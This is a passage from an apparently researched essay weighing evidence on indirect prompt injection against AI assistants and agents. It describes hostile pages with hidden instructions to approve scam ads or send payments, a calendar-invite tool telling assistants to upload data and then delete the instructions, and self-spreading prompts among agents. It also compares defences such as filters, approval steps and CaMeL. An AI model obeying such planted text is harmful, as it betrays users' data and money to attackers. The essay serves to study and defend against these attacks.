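Nakibly and Babo did find one real agent that had followed hidden text, though the text was harmless. The software project Fleet has hidden text in its pull request template asking any agent that fills it in to name its tool and model. The agent had done so in the pull request the researchers examined.

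### Hostile pages found by security companies

Security companies look for dangerous examples instead of counting everything in a fixed collection. This can find attacks that a broad scan would miss, but it gives little idea of how common such attacks are.

The best example is a scam page that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first reported in December 2025. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes the page, which advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 injections telling an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. The page's creator hid them in many ways, including text of zero size, text in several languages and encoded text that a script on the page decoded after a delay.

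This was clearly a hostile attempt, with a financial motive and some technical effort. The scammer also had a better reason than most to use an injection, because an advertising platform's AI reviewer may block a scam ad before customers see it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

A piece of malware found in 2025 similarly contained text meant to mislead AI models analysing it, according to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). The text failed against the models the researchers tried, and the program looked like an unfinished component or an experiment. In both cases, the author used prompt injection to get an ordinary scam or malicious program past an automated check, not to steal from an AI assistant's user.

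Unit 42 describes 12 cases. They include a page that imitated a betting site and presented itself to AI systems as the official one, several attempts to trigger payments, and a page with instructions for AI systems to print the same word five million times. Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what the injection asks for, because it has little information about which injections work. It therefore rates a single hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database as "critical", however unlikely any system is to obey it.

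Unit 42 also found that 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. It gives no totals, so readers cannot tell whether there were a handful of destructive injections or thousands. Counts of 6, 3 and 2 out of 21 would give almost the same percentages.

Forcepoint published a similar collection in April 2026, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It describes ten live pages and treats them all as the work of attackers. The most serious page gave AI agents step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. The same site appears in Unit 42's list, so adding the two lists would count it twice.

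Several of the other pages have more innocent explanations. One asked AI assistants for a secret key but also told them not to reveal "the flag". In security competitions, players try to find a hidden string called a flag, so the page may have been a puzzle whose author did not want AI to solve it. Another injection was labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover for an attack, though it could equally be an accurate label for a joke. A third, in a blog's footer, asked AI to credit the author and use the word "cows" repeatedly.

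Sewani also argues that shared wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". The web data does not support this well, because Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse of templates but no evidence of coordination, and people can easily copy a well-known phrase. Sewani describes one pattern, which sends users to a particular website, as among the most widely deployed. A template that closely fits this description accounts for 1,262 injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data, all on a single host. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the reports by Google and Forcepoint and concludes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

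In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), which counted prompts rather than web pages, found that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. This would be a thousand times the rate of injections on the web. Check Point inferred from the prompts' length that indirect injection was increasing, because attacks delivered through documents and agents tend to be longer, but it did not trace the prompts to planted text.

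Automatic detection can also be badly wrong. Of the items that the researchers reviewed in the GitHub research, the second AI model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 were. The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items the model had put in a different category. Check Point's detector may be much better, but a fivefold rise in detections is still weaker evidence than a fivefold rise in attacks that people have confirmed.

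### From planted text to a successful attack

Somebody who scans web pages can find planted text but can't tell whether an assistant received it, obeyed it or had the tools to do any damage. About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. If an assistant passes only the page's text to its model, the model never receives those injections.

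Some accounts claim more than their sources show. A Forcepoint marketing page calls the ten injections in Sewani's article "working attacks", although Sewani shows no AI system following any of them. In the TechRepublic article *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, Freestone (2026) wrote that, according to Google and Forcepoint, indirect prompt injection was "being executed against production AI systems". Google had reported instructions on web pages and had judged the destructive example it showed unlikely to succeed.

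Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint, Check Point and Zscaler all sell security products, so they have the same commercial interest as the companies that found EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. Unit 42's article lists its parent company's products near the beginning and at the end, and Sewani finishes by explaining how Forcepoint protects its customers. This is a reason to be careful with words such as "weaponized" and with percentages that have no totals, but not to think that the pages they found are fake, since other researchers could visit them.

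Nakibly and Babo also work for a security company, Radware, but their conclusion that attacks are rare does not help Radware's sales, and they published all of their findings with the reason for each label. Khodayari and colleagues were mostly academic researchers. These two studies deserve more weight than the vendors' collections on how common injections are, while the collections better show what some attackers are trying to do.

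### What public scans miss

Suppose Nadia's assistant reads 50 random web pages a day. If 8 pages per million contain an injection, it would encounter one about once every seven years, and one that tries to extract information less than once every 6,000 years. But an attacker who wants Nadia's files doesn't have to wait for her assistant to find his page. He can email her the injection, as the researchers did in their tests of EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

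That email would never appear in Common Crawl, which contains only public pages and skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. This excludes mailboxes, calendars, company chat and shared documents, along with most social media. Attackers can choose their victims in these places, and assistants have the most valuable access there. A search of the public web is therefore a poor way to find the kind of attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack AI.

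Careful attackers can also hide injections on the public web. They can show the injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and send everyone else, including an archive's crawler, a harmless page. They can put the instruction in an image, write it in a language the researchers did not search for, or avoid the usual phrases. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. They found mostly unsophisticated attacks, which is unsurprising because those were the easiest for them to find.

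In their GitHub search, Nakibly and Babo counted only text that GitHub hides from human readers, and they deliberately excluded injections in the visible title of an issue. Their method would therefore have missed the injection in Cline's repository on 28 January 2026, which was in a title and is the attack on GitHub most likely to have succeeded. It also excludes instructions in visible descriptions, in code and in the instruction files that worked well in GitInject's tests.

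Both counts also include attempts regardless of the target's value. One injection that takes over an agent with publishing credentials could do more damage than all 12,075 that Khodayari and colleagues found in the archive. A low rate means most people will rarely encounter an injection by chance, but it does not show that the total harm is small.

### Tools for sale

Proofpoint, which sells email security, is in a better position to notice attacks in private messages. In July 2026, its *Notes from Underground* reported that the company had not yet seen attackers use hidden instructions regularly or on a large scale. Proofpoint has little reason to understate a threat it stands to gain from, so this is useful evidence that such attacks were still uncommon in the email it could observe.

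But Proofpoint also found people on closed criminal forums advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. The tools, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month, could generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions. Some sellers also planned to put instructions in online advertisements, where an agent would read them while visiting an otherwise ordinary website.

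The calendar tool disguised its instructions as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it. The instructions told any assistant summarising the invitation to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Nassi and colleagues had demonstrated attacks on Google's Gemini through calendar invitations the year before, so at least one published method now has a close equivalent in the criminal market.

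It is unclear how well any of these tools work. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental, and in one of the PDF files, the instruction was in a part that an AI agent might never process. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, did not flag that file. Avoiding detection would help a criminal, but antivirus programs are not designed to detect instructions written as ordinary text, so this result does not show that the attack works. The advertisements are good evidence that somebody expects to make money by selling injections, but not that anyone has bought the tools or made money by using them.

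Proofpoint speculates that criminals have not used the attack more often because deceiving people still works well. It expects more criminals to try it as companies adopt more AI applications.

### Known victims

None of the reports by Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42, Sewani, Proofpoint, or Nakibly and Babo identifies a person or company that an injection harmed. Most of these researchers would have had no way to find one, because they could read the attacker's web page or GitHub issue but could not see what the assistants that read it did. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 GitHub attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, many of them months after the attackers had posted them. Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on models in a laboratory but did not establish whether the projects' own agents had followed the hidden instructions.

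The Cline compromise is the best-documented case in which an injection probably led to harm. It left traces in GitHub's public record. There may be other victims whose cases have never become public, since the evidence of a theft through an employee's mailbox, for example, would be in private logs.

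## Why patches close routes but leave the flaw

Makers of AI assistants fixed most of the flaws that researchers reported, but researchers kept finding new ones in the same products. Most fixes blocked a route that one attack had used and did little about the model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

Suppose instructions in the houseplant newsletter make Nadia's assistant send the stranger her bank statement by putting it in an image address. The maker can stop the assistant from loading outside images, which ends that theft for every customer. But the assistant will still follow instructions in the next newsletter, so the stranger can try a link or a web search instead. The maker could instead remove the assistant's permission to open bank statements. That would protect the statements whichever route the stranger tried, but the assistant could no longer help Nadia with them.

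Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did not prevent SearchLeak a year later. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork, an agent for people who do not program. According to VentureBeat, PromptArmor got Cowork to send out private data through one of Anthropic's own web addresses, which the agent's restrictions allowed. The attack worked with Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

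Blocking routes is still worth doing, partly because it is fast. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google can edit a central configuration to change which web addresses Gemini may show or which tools it may use in sequence. Google uses these "point fixes" against urgent threats because retraining a model takes longer.

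### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds

SQL injection was once as common as prompt injection could become, and developers found a fix that removed the flaw itself. David C wrote his December 2025 article because he noticed that many security professionals expected prompt injection to work the same way. His own agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had encouraged the comparison two years earlier when it said that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

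The comparison holds for the cause, which is that the system confuses data with instructions. Several other well-known flaws, including buffer overflows, have the same cause. In a buffer overflow, data too long for its space in memory spills into other parts of memory, where the computer may run it as code.

The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Parameterised queries enforce a separation between code and data that database engines already make, and some ARM processors similarly tag memory by purpose to stop programs from misusing data as code. A language model has no such separation to enforce, so labels, training and scanning can make it less likely to obey injected instructions but cannot guarantee that it won't.

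David C sees "a good chance" that no equivalent fix will ever come, but he isn't certain. His argument is about how models work now and might not apply to a different kind of model, though some attacks still succeed against the rotated embeddings of Zverev and colleagues.

The comparison also oversimplifies the history of SQL injection. Better defaults made the attack rare on websites only after about a decade of breaches. Even a complete fix protects only the software that uses it, and in 2026 criminals exploited LiteLLM because its developers had not used the standard one. Developers who expect a complete fix for prompt injection may give an assistant access that would be safe only if that fix existed.

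### What the makers say about a solution

Google is the most direct of the three large American makers. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". In early 2025, Google's security researchers had already written that they did not expect a "silver bullet", in a passage Willison quotes in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*.

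In 2023, OpenAI hoped that its ChatML labels might eventually solve prompt injection. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims only that Astra is the company's most robust model to date against such attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection. Both statements compare a model with its predecessors, and neither is a claim that the problem is solved or ever will be.

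### Training and filters

Training and filters both lower the share of attacks that work. OpenAI uses an AI model called GPT-Red to search for successful attacks, then trains its other models to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations on them, and uses the results to retrain both Gemini and the filters around it. Training on many variations does more than patching a single attack, because the model may also resist wordings it has never seen.

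A filter inspects outside text before the main model reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several filters on AgentDojo, using an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without a defence, 57.7% of attacks succeeded. An injection detector cut this to 8.0%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.0% to 41.5%. The researchers' own filter, a second model that removes suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns, stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks.

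Bhagwatkar and colleagues thought such a simple filter could get a perfect score only because the attacks in the standard tests were weak, so they did not conclude that they had solved the problem.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) used attacks that are harder to recognise. In one of its 90 cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's records allow a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false reason for paying $1,074.99. The buyer leaves the agent's task unchanged and only supplies a wrong figure.

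With a defence that detects and removes injections, attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, while attacks that misstated the current facts succeeded 12.1% of the time. A defence that restricts which tools the agent may use, and how, only reduced the success rate from 17.0% with no defence to 15.4%. The agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so a rule that restricts tools is unlikely to block it.

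Zhang and colleagues count these cases as prompt injection because the buyer has no authority to set the refund. Some of them would be ordinary lies under a definition that requires an instruction. The agent's owner loses the same amount under either definition, and a filter that looks for commands will miss many of the cases.

### Resistance figures from late 2026

In the GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 0.21% of attacks still succeeded. OpenAI averaged the results over individual queries to the model, so they show how often a single attempt succeeds, not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through.

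A month later, OpenAI reported a score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). This means attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time, almost 14 times Astra's rate. A customer who reads about the best model and deploys another may get much less protection.

Anthropic's figures come from different tests, so they cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's. Citing the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports that 0.41% of adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the model's behaviour, and this one had 200 attempts at each scenario.

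Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The September and October figures may be too high or too low for these models.

A maker's test also may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August results for three earlier models. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, with 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeding, against 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. Yet when Nakibly and Babo replayed GitHub attacks on five models, Luna was the only one that followed any of them. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability depends on what the attacker can reach, which other safeguards the product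 has and how often anyone attacks it.

### How a small rate grows

Suppose each of an attacker's attempts has a 0.21% chance of success, independent of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 0.9979, so the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9979ⁿ. That is 19% after 100 attempts, 50% after 330 and 88% after 1,000. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, the attacker reaches 50% after 24 attempts.

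Willison goes too far when he calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security because an attacker needs only one success. An attacker who needs 330 attempts instead of 24 spends more and gives the product's maker more chances to notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, since attackers will probably have to refine their attacks before one works.

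However, the attempts are unlikely to be independent. If a thousand assistants run the same model, an email that fails on the first will probably fail on most of the others, so sending more copies raises the chance of success less than the formula predicts. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than predicted.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how far off the formula can be. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports that attacks on a desktop agent succeeded about 18% of the time on the first attempt and nearly 80% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 80% after about eight, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts. Persistence still raised the attacker's chances more than fourfold, and persistent attacks succeeded more than half the time even with Anthropic's additional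 safeguards switched on.

### Asking the user first

An approval step does not change the model, but it requires a person to approve the model's decision before the system acts on it. The attacker then has to get past both the model and the person.

OpenAI's version, Safe Url, checks whether an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer, according to Blockchain News. It covers searches by Deep Research, the ChatGPT mode that Radware attacked in ShadowLeak. Because it asks only when data is about to be sent, it should interrupt people less than requiring approval for every tool call. It doesn't protect against an injection that slants an answer or deletes a file.

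Human oversight can fail too. Many programmers tell their coding agents to stop asking for approval, and an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. Anthropic advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, but Willison thought it was unfair to expect this of people who are not programmers.

Lists of actions that need no approval create another weakness. In a talk reported by Poireault, OWASP contributor Fogel said these lists had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

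### Separating untrusted text from actions

The remaining approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and limits what the attacker can gain. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once Nadia's assistant had read the newsletter, it could do only what the stranger is allowed to do, which does not include opening her bank statement. This strict rule would also stop the assistant from using her files to answer a customer's email.

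Meta's "rule of two" is looser. Without human approval, an agent may meet at most two of the three conditions for data theft in one session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the conditions.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. It splits the work between two models and ordinary software that neither model can override. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to email her accountant the total from the plumber's latest invoice.

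1. A privileged model reads Nadia's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total, looks up the accountant in Nadia's contacts and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the invoice. The privileged model never sees what the invoice contains.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
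4. The interpreter labels each value with its source. The total came from the plumber's email and the address came from Nadia's contacts.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy, for instance that a recipient's address must come from Nadia or her contacts. If a value breaks the policy, the email does not go out.

An attacker might hide an instruction in the invoice to forward Nadia's bank statements. The quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return the wrong text instead of the total. The program has no step that opens bank statements, and the invoice can't add one.

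CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues reproduce in their comparison, show no successful attacks. This is more convincing than a filter's perfect score on the same test, because CaMeL does not have to recognise an attack to contain it. However, the agent completed only 53.6% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, against 83.0% for the undefended agent in the researchers' own run. When the tasks included attacks, CaMeL completed 54.5% and the undefended agent 50.0%. CaMeL therefore makes an assistant much less useful if it rarely encounters injections, which may help explain why makers have put so much effort into training instead.

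Somebody also has to write the policies for each kind of work, and a careless policy would let an attack through. Even a good policy controls only where a value comes from. Zhang and colleagues point out that designs of this kind cannot check whether the content they admit is correct. If the policy lets the plumber's email supply the total, anyone who can write that email can still make Nadia's accountant record the wrong amount.

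## Does the record support the claim?

The record supports the weak form of the deployment claim, that working exploits appear once products offer something to steal, but not the strong form, that criminals use such exploits at scale. The evidence for the weak form is also weaker than it looks, because other explanations predict much of the same history.

### Scoring the predictions of 2023

Greshake and colleagues gave no dates for the harms they predicted, so a reader can check only whether each harm occurred and how far it progressed. The table gives the earliest date for each stage among the public cases discussed so far. A dash means those cases include no example.

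| Predicted harm | Demonstration | Production vulnerability | CVE record | Hostile attempt | Exploitation with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | February 2023 | June 2023, Bing Chat | February 2025, GitLab | January 2026, Cline | Very likely by early February 2026, Cline's credentials |
| Fraud | Spring 2023 | Spring 2023, Bing Chat | Possibly August 2026, a "spoofing" flaw in Edge | December 2025, scam advertisement | – |
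| Manipulated answers | May 2023 | Disputed: OpenAI called false memories a safety issue in 2024 | – | Probably by October 2025, web pages promoting products | – |
| Disruption | May 2023 | 2025, deleted calendar events in Gemini | August 2026, Context7 | Probably by October 2025, destructive commands on web pages | – |
| Tampered code | February 2023 | August 2025, GitHub Copilot | August 2025, GitHub Copilot | January 2026, Cline | Very likely 17 February 2026, Cline's users |
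| Spreading between systems | February 2023 | – | – | By March 2026, Moltbook | – |
| Persistence | February 2023 | September 2024, ChatGPT's memory | August 2026, consumer Copilot | By March 2026, Moltbook | – |
| Remote control | February 2023 | August 2025, GitHub Copilot, using ordinary malware | August 2025, GitHub Copilot | – | – |

Makers have acknowledged flaws behind six of the eight harms, and people have attempted seven of them. The last column has only two entries, and both come from the Cline compromise, so they count as one case.

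Some of the predictions only loosely match what happened. Greshake and colleagues expected planted text to change the code that GitHub Copilot suggested, but the coding agents of 2025 could run commands themselves, so the actual harm was worse. They also predicted remote control through a model that kept fetching new orders from an attacker's server, but this has remained rare. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, found only two such attacks, one on ChatGPT in October 2024 and Reprompt, the attack on Microsoft's consumer Copilot, in January 2026. In other cases, such as the attack on Claude computer use, the injection only got ordinary malware onto the machine, and the malware gave the attacker remote control.

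The predicted categories are also broad. Almost any later attack would fit under data theft, fraud or disruption, which makes a match weak evidence of foresight. Greshake and colleagues adapted the categories from existing lists of cyber threats, and wrote that it was "conceivable" to map all known threats onto the new applications.

Greshake and colleagues' narrower predictions are more informative, and the results are mixed. They expected website owners to use injections for undisclosed advertising, much as owners already adjust their pages to rank well in search engines. Google found businesses doing this, and one elaborate example seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. They also suggested that a government might use a hijacked chatbot to identify journalists or whistle-blowers, but the searches of the web and GitHub found nothing resembling that.

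### Prompts that spread themselves

Of the harms, spreading has the widest gap between what researchers have shown and what has happened in practice. In 2023, the only evidence was a mock application that forwarded an email. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi went further in March 2024, when they first published Morris II, a self-copying prompt for email assistants.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes their test. The assistants stored incoming mail and retrieved old messages when writing new ones. A planted message contained instructions for the assistant to copy those instructions, along with sensitive details from the victim's mail, into whatever it wrote. The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose email is a standard research dataset. In one configuration, about one in five messages from an infected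 assistant compromised a new assistant.

Whether a prompt like this keeps spreading depends on how many new assistants each infected one reaches. If each message has a one-in-five chance of infecting a vulnerable assistant, an infected assistant that writes to ten of them infects two on average, and the prompt spreads; one that writes to three infects 0.6 on average, and the prompt dies out. The recipients must also use software that stores and retrieves the message automatically. The experiment showed that such a worm is feasible in a controlled setting, but it is not evidence that one has spread through real email.

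Morris II relied on software that copied incoming text into later prompts. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which one agent has to persuade the next. They used a language model to write prompts and improve them over many rounds, then gave a prompt to one agent and checked whether others took it up. In one setting, agents exchanged messages in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation, so a prompt could survive only if an agent saved it in a file.

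The researchers found prompts for four unwanted actions, including deleting files and running an unknown install script, that spread through several meetings in a row. A prompt for stealing secrets, which would interest a criminal most, never spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, though it had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. Agents that saved the prompt in the file defining their personality, which the software loads at every start, infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere.

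Defence was comparatively easy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not pass the prompts on, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Adding one paragraph of warning to Haiku's instructions stopped the spread. The researchers then tried more than 150 new prompts written to get around the warning, and none spread to more than one new agent.

Moltbook, a social network whose participants are all AI agents, provided a test outside the laboratory. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments there between 27 January and 9 March 2026. The network had things worth stealing, since agents had leaked access keys in public and the researchers found 3,529 Ethereum cryptocurrency addresses with confirmed transactions.

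Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for attempts at self-spreading prompts. After removing one large spam campaign, they filtered the remaining 700,000 posts by keyword and had a model judge the matches. About 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, looked like attempts. In the most prominent attempt, a post asked agents to write in a particular community, save the request in their memory and repeat it in future posts. Seven accounts posting on a synchronised schedule wrote most of the messages. Some other agents complied, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven did. A campaign for a mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, possibly because people had taken an interest in it.

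This is fairly good evidence that no such prompt spread widely in Moltbook's first weeks. The search relied on explicit phrases, so it could have missed a subtler prompt, and it covered only posts, though comments were far more numerous. But the result agrees with an experiment on a local copy of the network, where the researchers' prompts also failed to spread by text alone. Agents trusted public posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the planted one. Ideas may also spread poorly on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered.

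*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, tested in a contained virtual network, that runs its own language model to work out how to break into each new machine. Unlike a self-spreading prompt, this worm uses the model as a tool rather than attacking it, so the experiment has little bearing on prompt injection.

### What an attack costs and what it earns

Google attributed the crude injections it found in its April 2026 scan to attackers weighing effort against reward. It argued that indirect injection had seemed exotic and difficult, and that a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. Google expected both conditions to change soon. More capable systems are more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to use AI agents to automate their own work, which reduces the effort an attack takes.

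This conflicts with the 2023 view of Greshake and colleagues that attackers would have an incentive because injection was so easy. Both can be right, because writing the instruction is only a small part of an attack. The attacker also has to get a valuable assistant to read it, extract something from the assistant and turn that into money.

Prompt injection can be cheap to attempt and still pay a thief less than ordinary phishing, as a rough calculation illustrates. The figures are invented, except for the two models' rates. Suppose a thief emails 10,000 people, 5% of them use an assistant that reads their mail, and 10% of those users ask a question that brings up the planted message. The thief then has 50 chances. If the assistant obeys 2.87% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol, he can expect one or two successes. At the 0.21% reported for GPT-6 Astra, he would have to send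 about 95,000 emails for each success. An ordinary phishing email that fools one person in a thousand would get him ten passwords from the original 10,000.

The calculation is different for an agent that answers every new issue in a public code repository. The agent is almost certain to read the planted text, posting it is free, and the attacker may gain credentials that reach millions of computers. If the cost argument is right, early victims will be the owners and users of projects with unattended coding agents. The Cline case fits, but anyone making the argument now already knows about it, so it is weak evidence for the argument until more cases follow the same pattern.

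The argument also fits the kinds of injection people plant. Most of the clearly deceptive injections on the web promote a product or a person. Adding a hidden line to a page takes its owner almost no effort or money, so even a small chance of a small benefit makes it worthwhile.

It fits the timing less well. Assistants with access to a mailbox reached ordinary paying customers in May 2023. If unreliable models and high costs were holding criminals back, attacks should have increased as agents improved. Google saw malicious pages increase over the winter of 2025–2026, but Nakibly and Babo found no growth in attacks on GitHub between June and September 2026. Proofpoint found injection tools for sale in July, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing such tools to use against AI agents. The tools may be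 for sale because demand is growing, or only because sellers hope it will.

Some attacks have also become harder. In 2023, one prepared web page was enough to steal an email through ChatGPT's plugins. Two years later, EchoLeak had to get past several defences in turn. As successful attacks on office assistants became more valuable, they also took more work, which may be why there was no obvious moment when criminals started using them.

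### Value to researchers and value to criminals

A researcher can profit from an exploit without stealing anything, through a reward from the product's maker, an invitation to speak, or new customers for a security company. To profit from the same exploit, a criminal has to steal other people's data and find someone to buy it.

If researchers' rewards drive the search for exploits, exploits should appear soonest in famous new products that anyone can test cheaply. If value to criminals drives it, they should appear soonest in products with the most saleable data, even if those products are obscure or hard to access.

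The intervals between launch and first exploit look more like the researchers' pattern. An attack on Claude computer use, then a trial feature, came within two days of launch. The first public theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could search a company's mail and files, took 287 days. Delays in access and disclosure explain part of the difference, but a thief would hardly have attacked the two products in that order. Much of the evidence for the weak form therefore supports a less interesting claim, that exploits appear once a product offers something to demonstrate.

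The rewards available to researchers also make hostile attempts harder to count. Some of the people behind the GitHub attacks may have been researchers, and the Cline attacker was probably a bug hunter. These cases belong in the record because someone seeking a reward or a reputation can still harm strangers, but they are poor evidence about what organised criminals find profitable.

### Other explanations for the same record

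Some of the attacks on coding tools may have worked because agents had become reliable enough to carry out planted instructions. In 2023, the injections that Greshake and colleagues tried on GitHub Copilot lost much of their effect in larger programs, whereas in Khan's tests for the Cline disclosure, Claude installed the attacker's program every time. But greater reliability cannot explain the early thefts, because Rehberger stole an email through ChatGPT in a test within a week of plugins reaching all paying subscribers.

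Newer models are also often better at resisting injections, as the GitInject tests showed. Reliability and deployment are hard to separate because companies release a feature when they think their models can handle it.

More research could produce a rising number of exploits even if the products stayed the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. These results may reflect new weaknesses, but they may equally reflect how many people now look for them.

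The public record cannot show how much of the rise in reported exploits came from greater research effort, because researchers rarely report which products they failed to break or how many hours they spent. The exploits still show that the products were vulnerable, since more effort does not create a flaw. But their dates and totals are unreliable measures of how quickly the danger grew. Researchers also choose products to examine partly because many people use them, so wider deployment itself leads to more research.

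Old weaknesses clearly contributed to the attacks. Shifat and colleagues found 99 types of coding weakness in the 295 advisories they collected, and none was new to language models. In the sample they examined more closely, 37% of the advisories combined several kinds of risk. At Cline, an injection needed the shared cache to reach the publishing credentials, and an outsider could not have used the cache without a way into the pipeline, which the injection provided. When an attack needs both, it makes little sense to ask which contributed more. Knowing that ordinary mistakes multiply the damage is still useful, because it suggests where to expect the next serious case.

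The best explanation for why the expected victims have not appeared is that easier attacks pay better. Proofpoint favours this explanation, and the conventional break-ins at AI infrastructure in 2026 are consistent with it. Unreliable models are a less convincing explanation, since at least one model from 2026 still followed some of the real GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed. Nobody has published a comparison of what criminals earn from each method, which would be direct evidence. Without one, the explanation that easier attacks pay better is plausible, but it could be used to explain any length of delay.

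### Foreseen attacks that went differently

Prompt injection is already known to have reached real products, so a fairer test of the deployment claim would also include attacks that researchers predicted just as clearly but that have different histories.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels. Researchers usually find the alteration with gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the model's output. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), the early papers described attacks on simple image classifiers by attackers with full knowledge of the model, and only hinted that someone might attack a real system the same way.

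Companies later relied on classifiers to catch malware, fraud and phishing, so criminals had much to gain by fooling them. Yet *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that real attackers used simple tactics and that security teams had therefore given adversarial examples little priority. The paper drew on three case studies, and the material released with it includes screenshots of 100 phishing pages it describes as "evasive".

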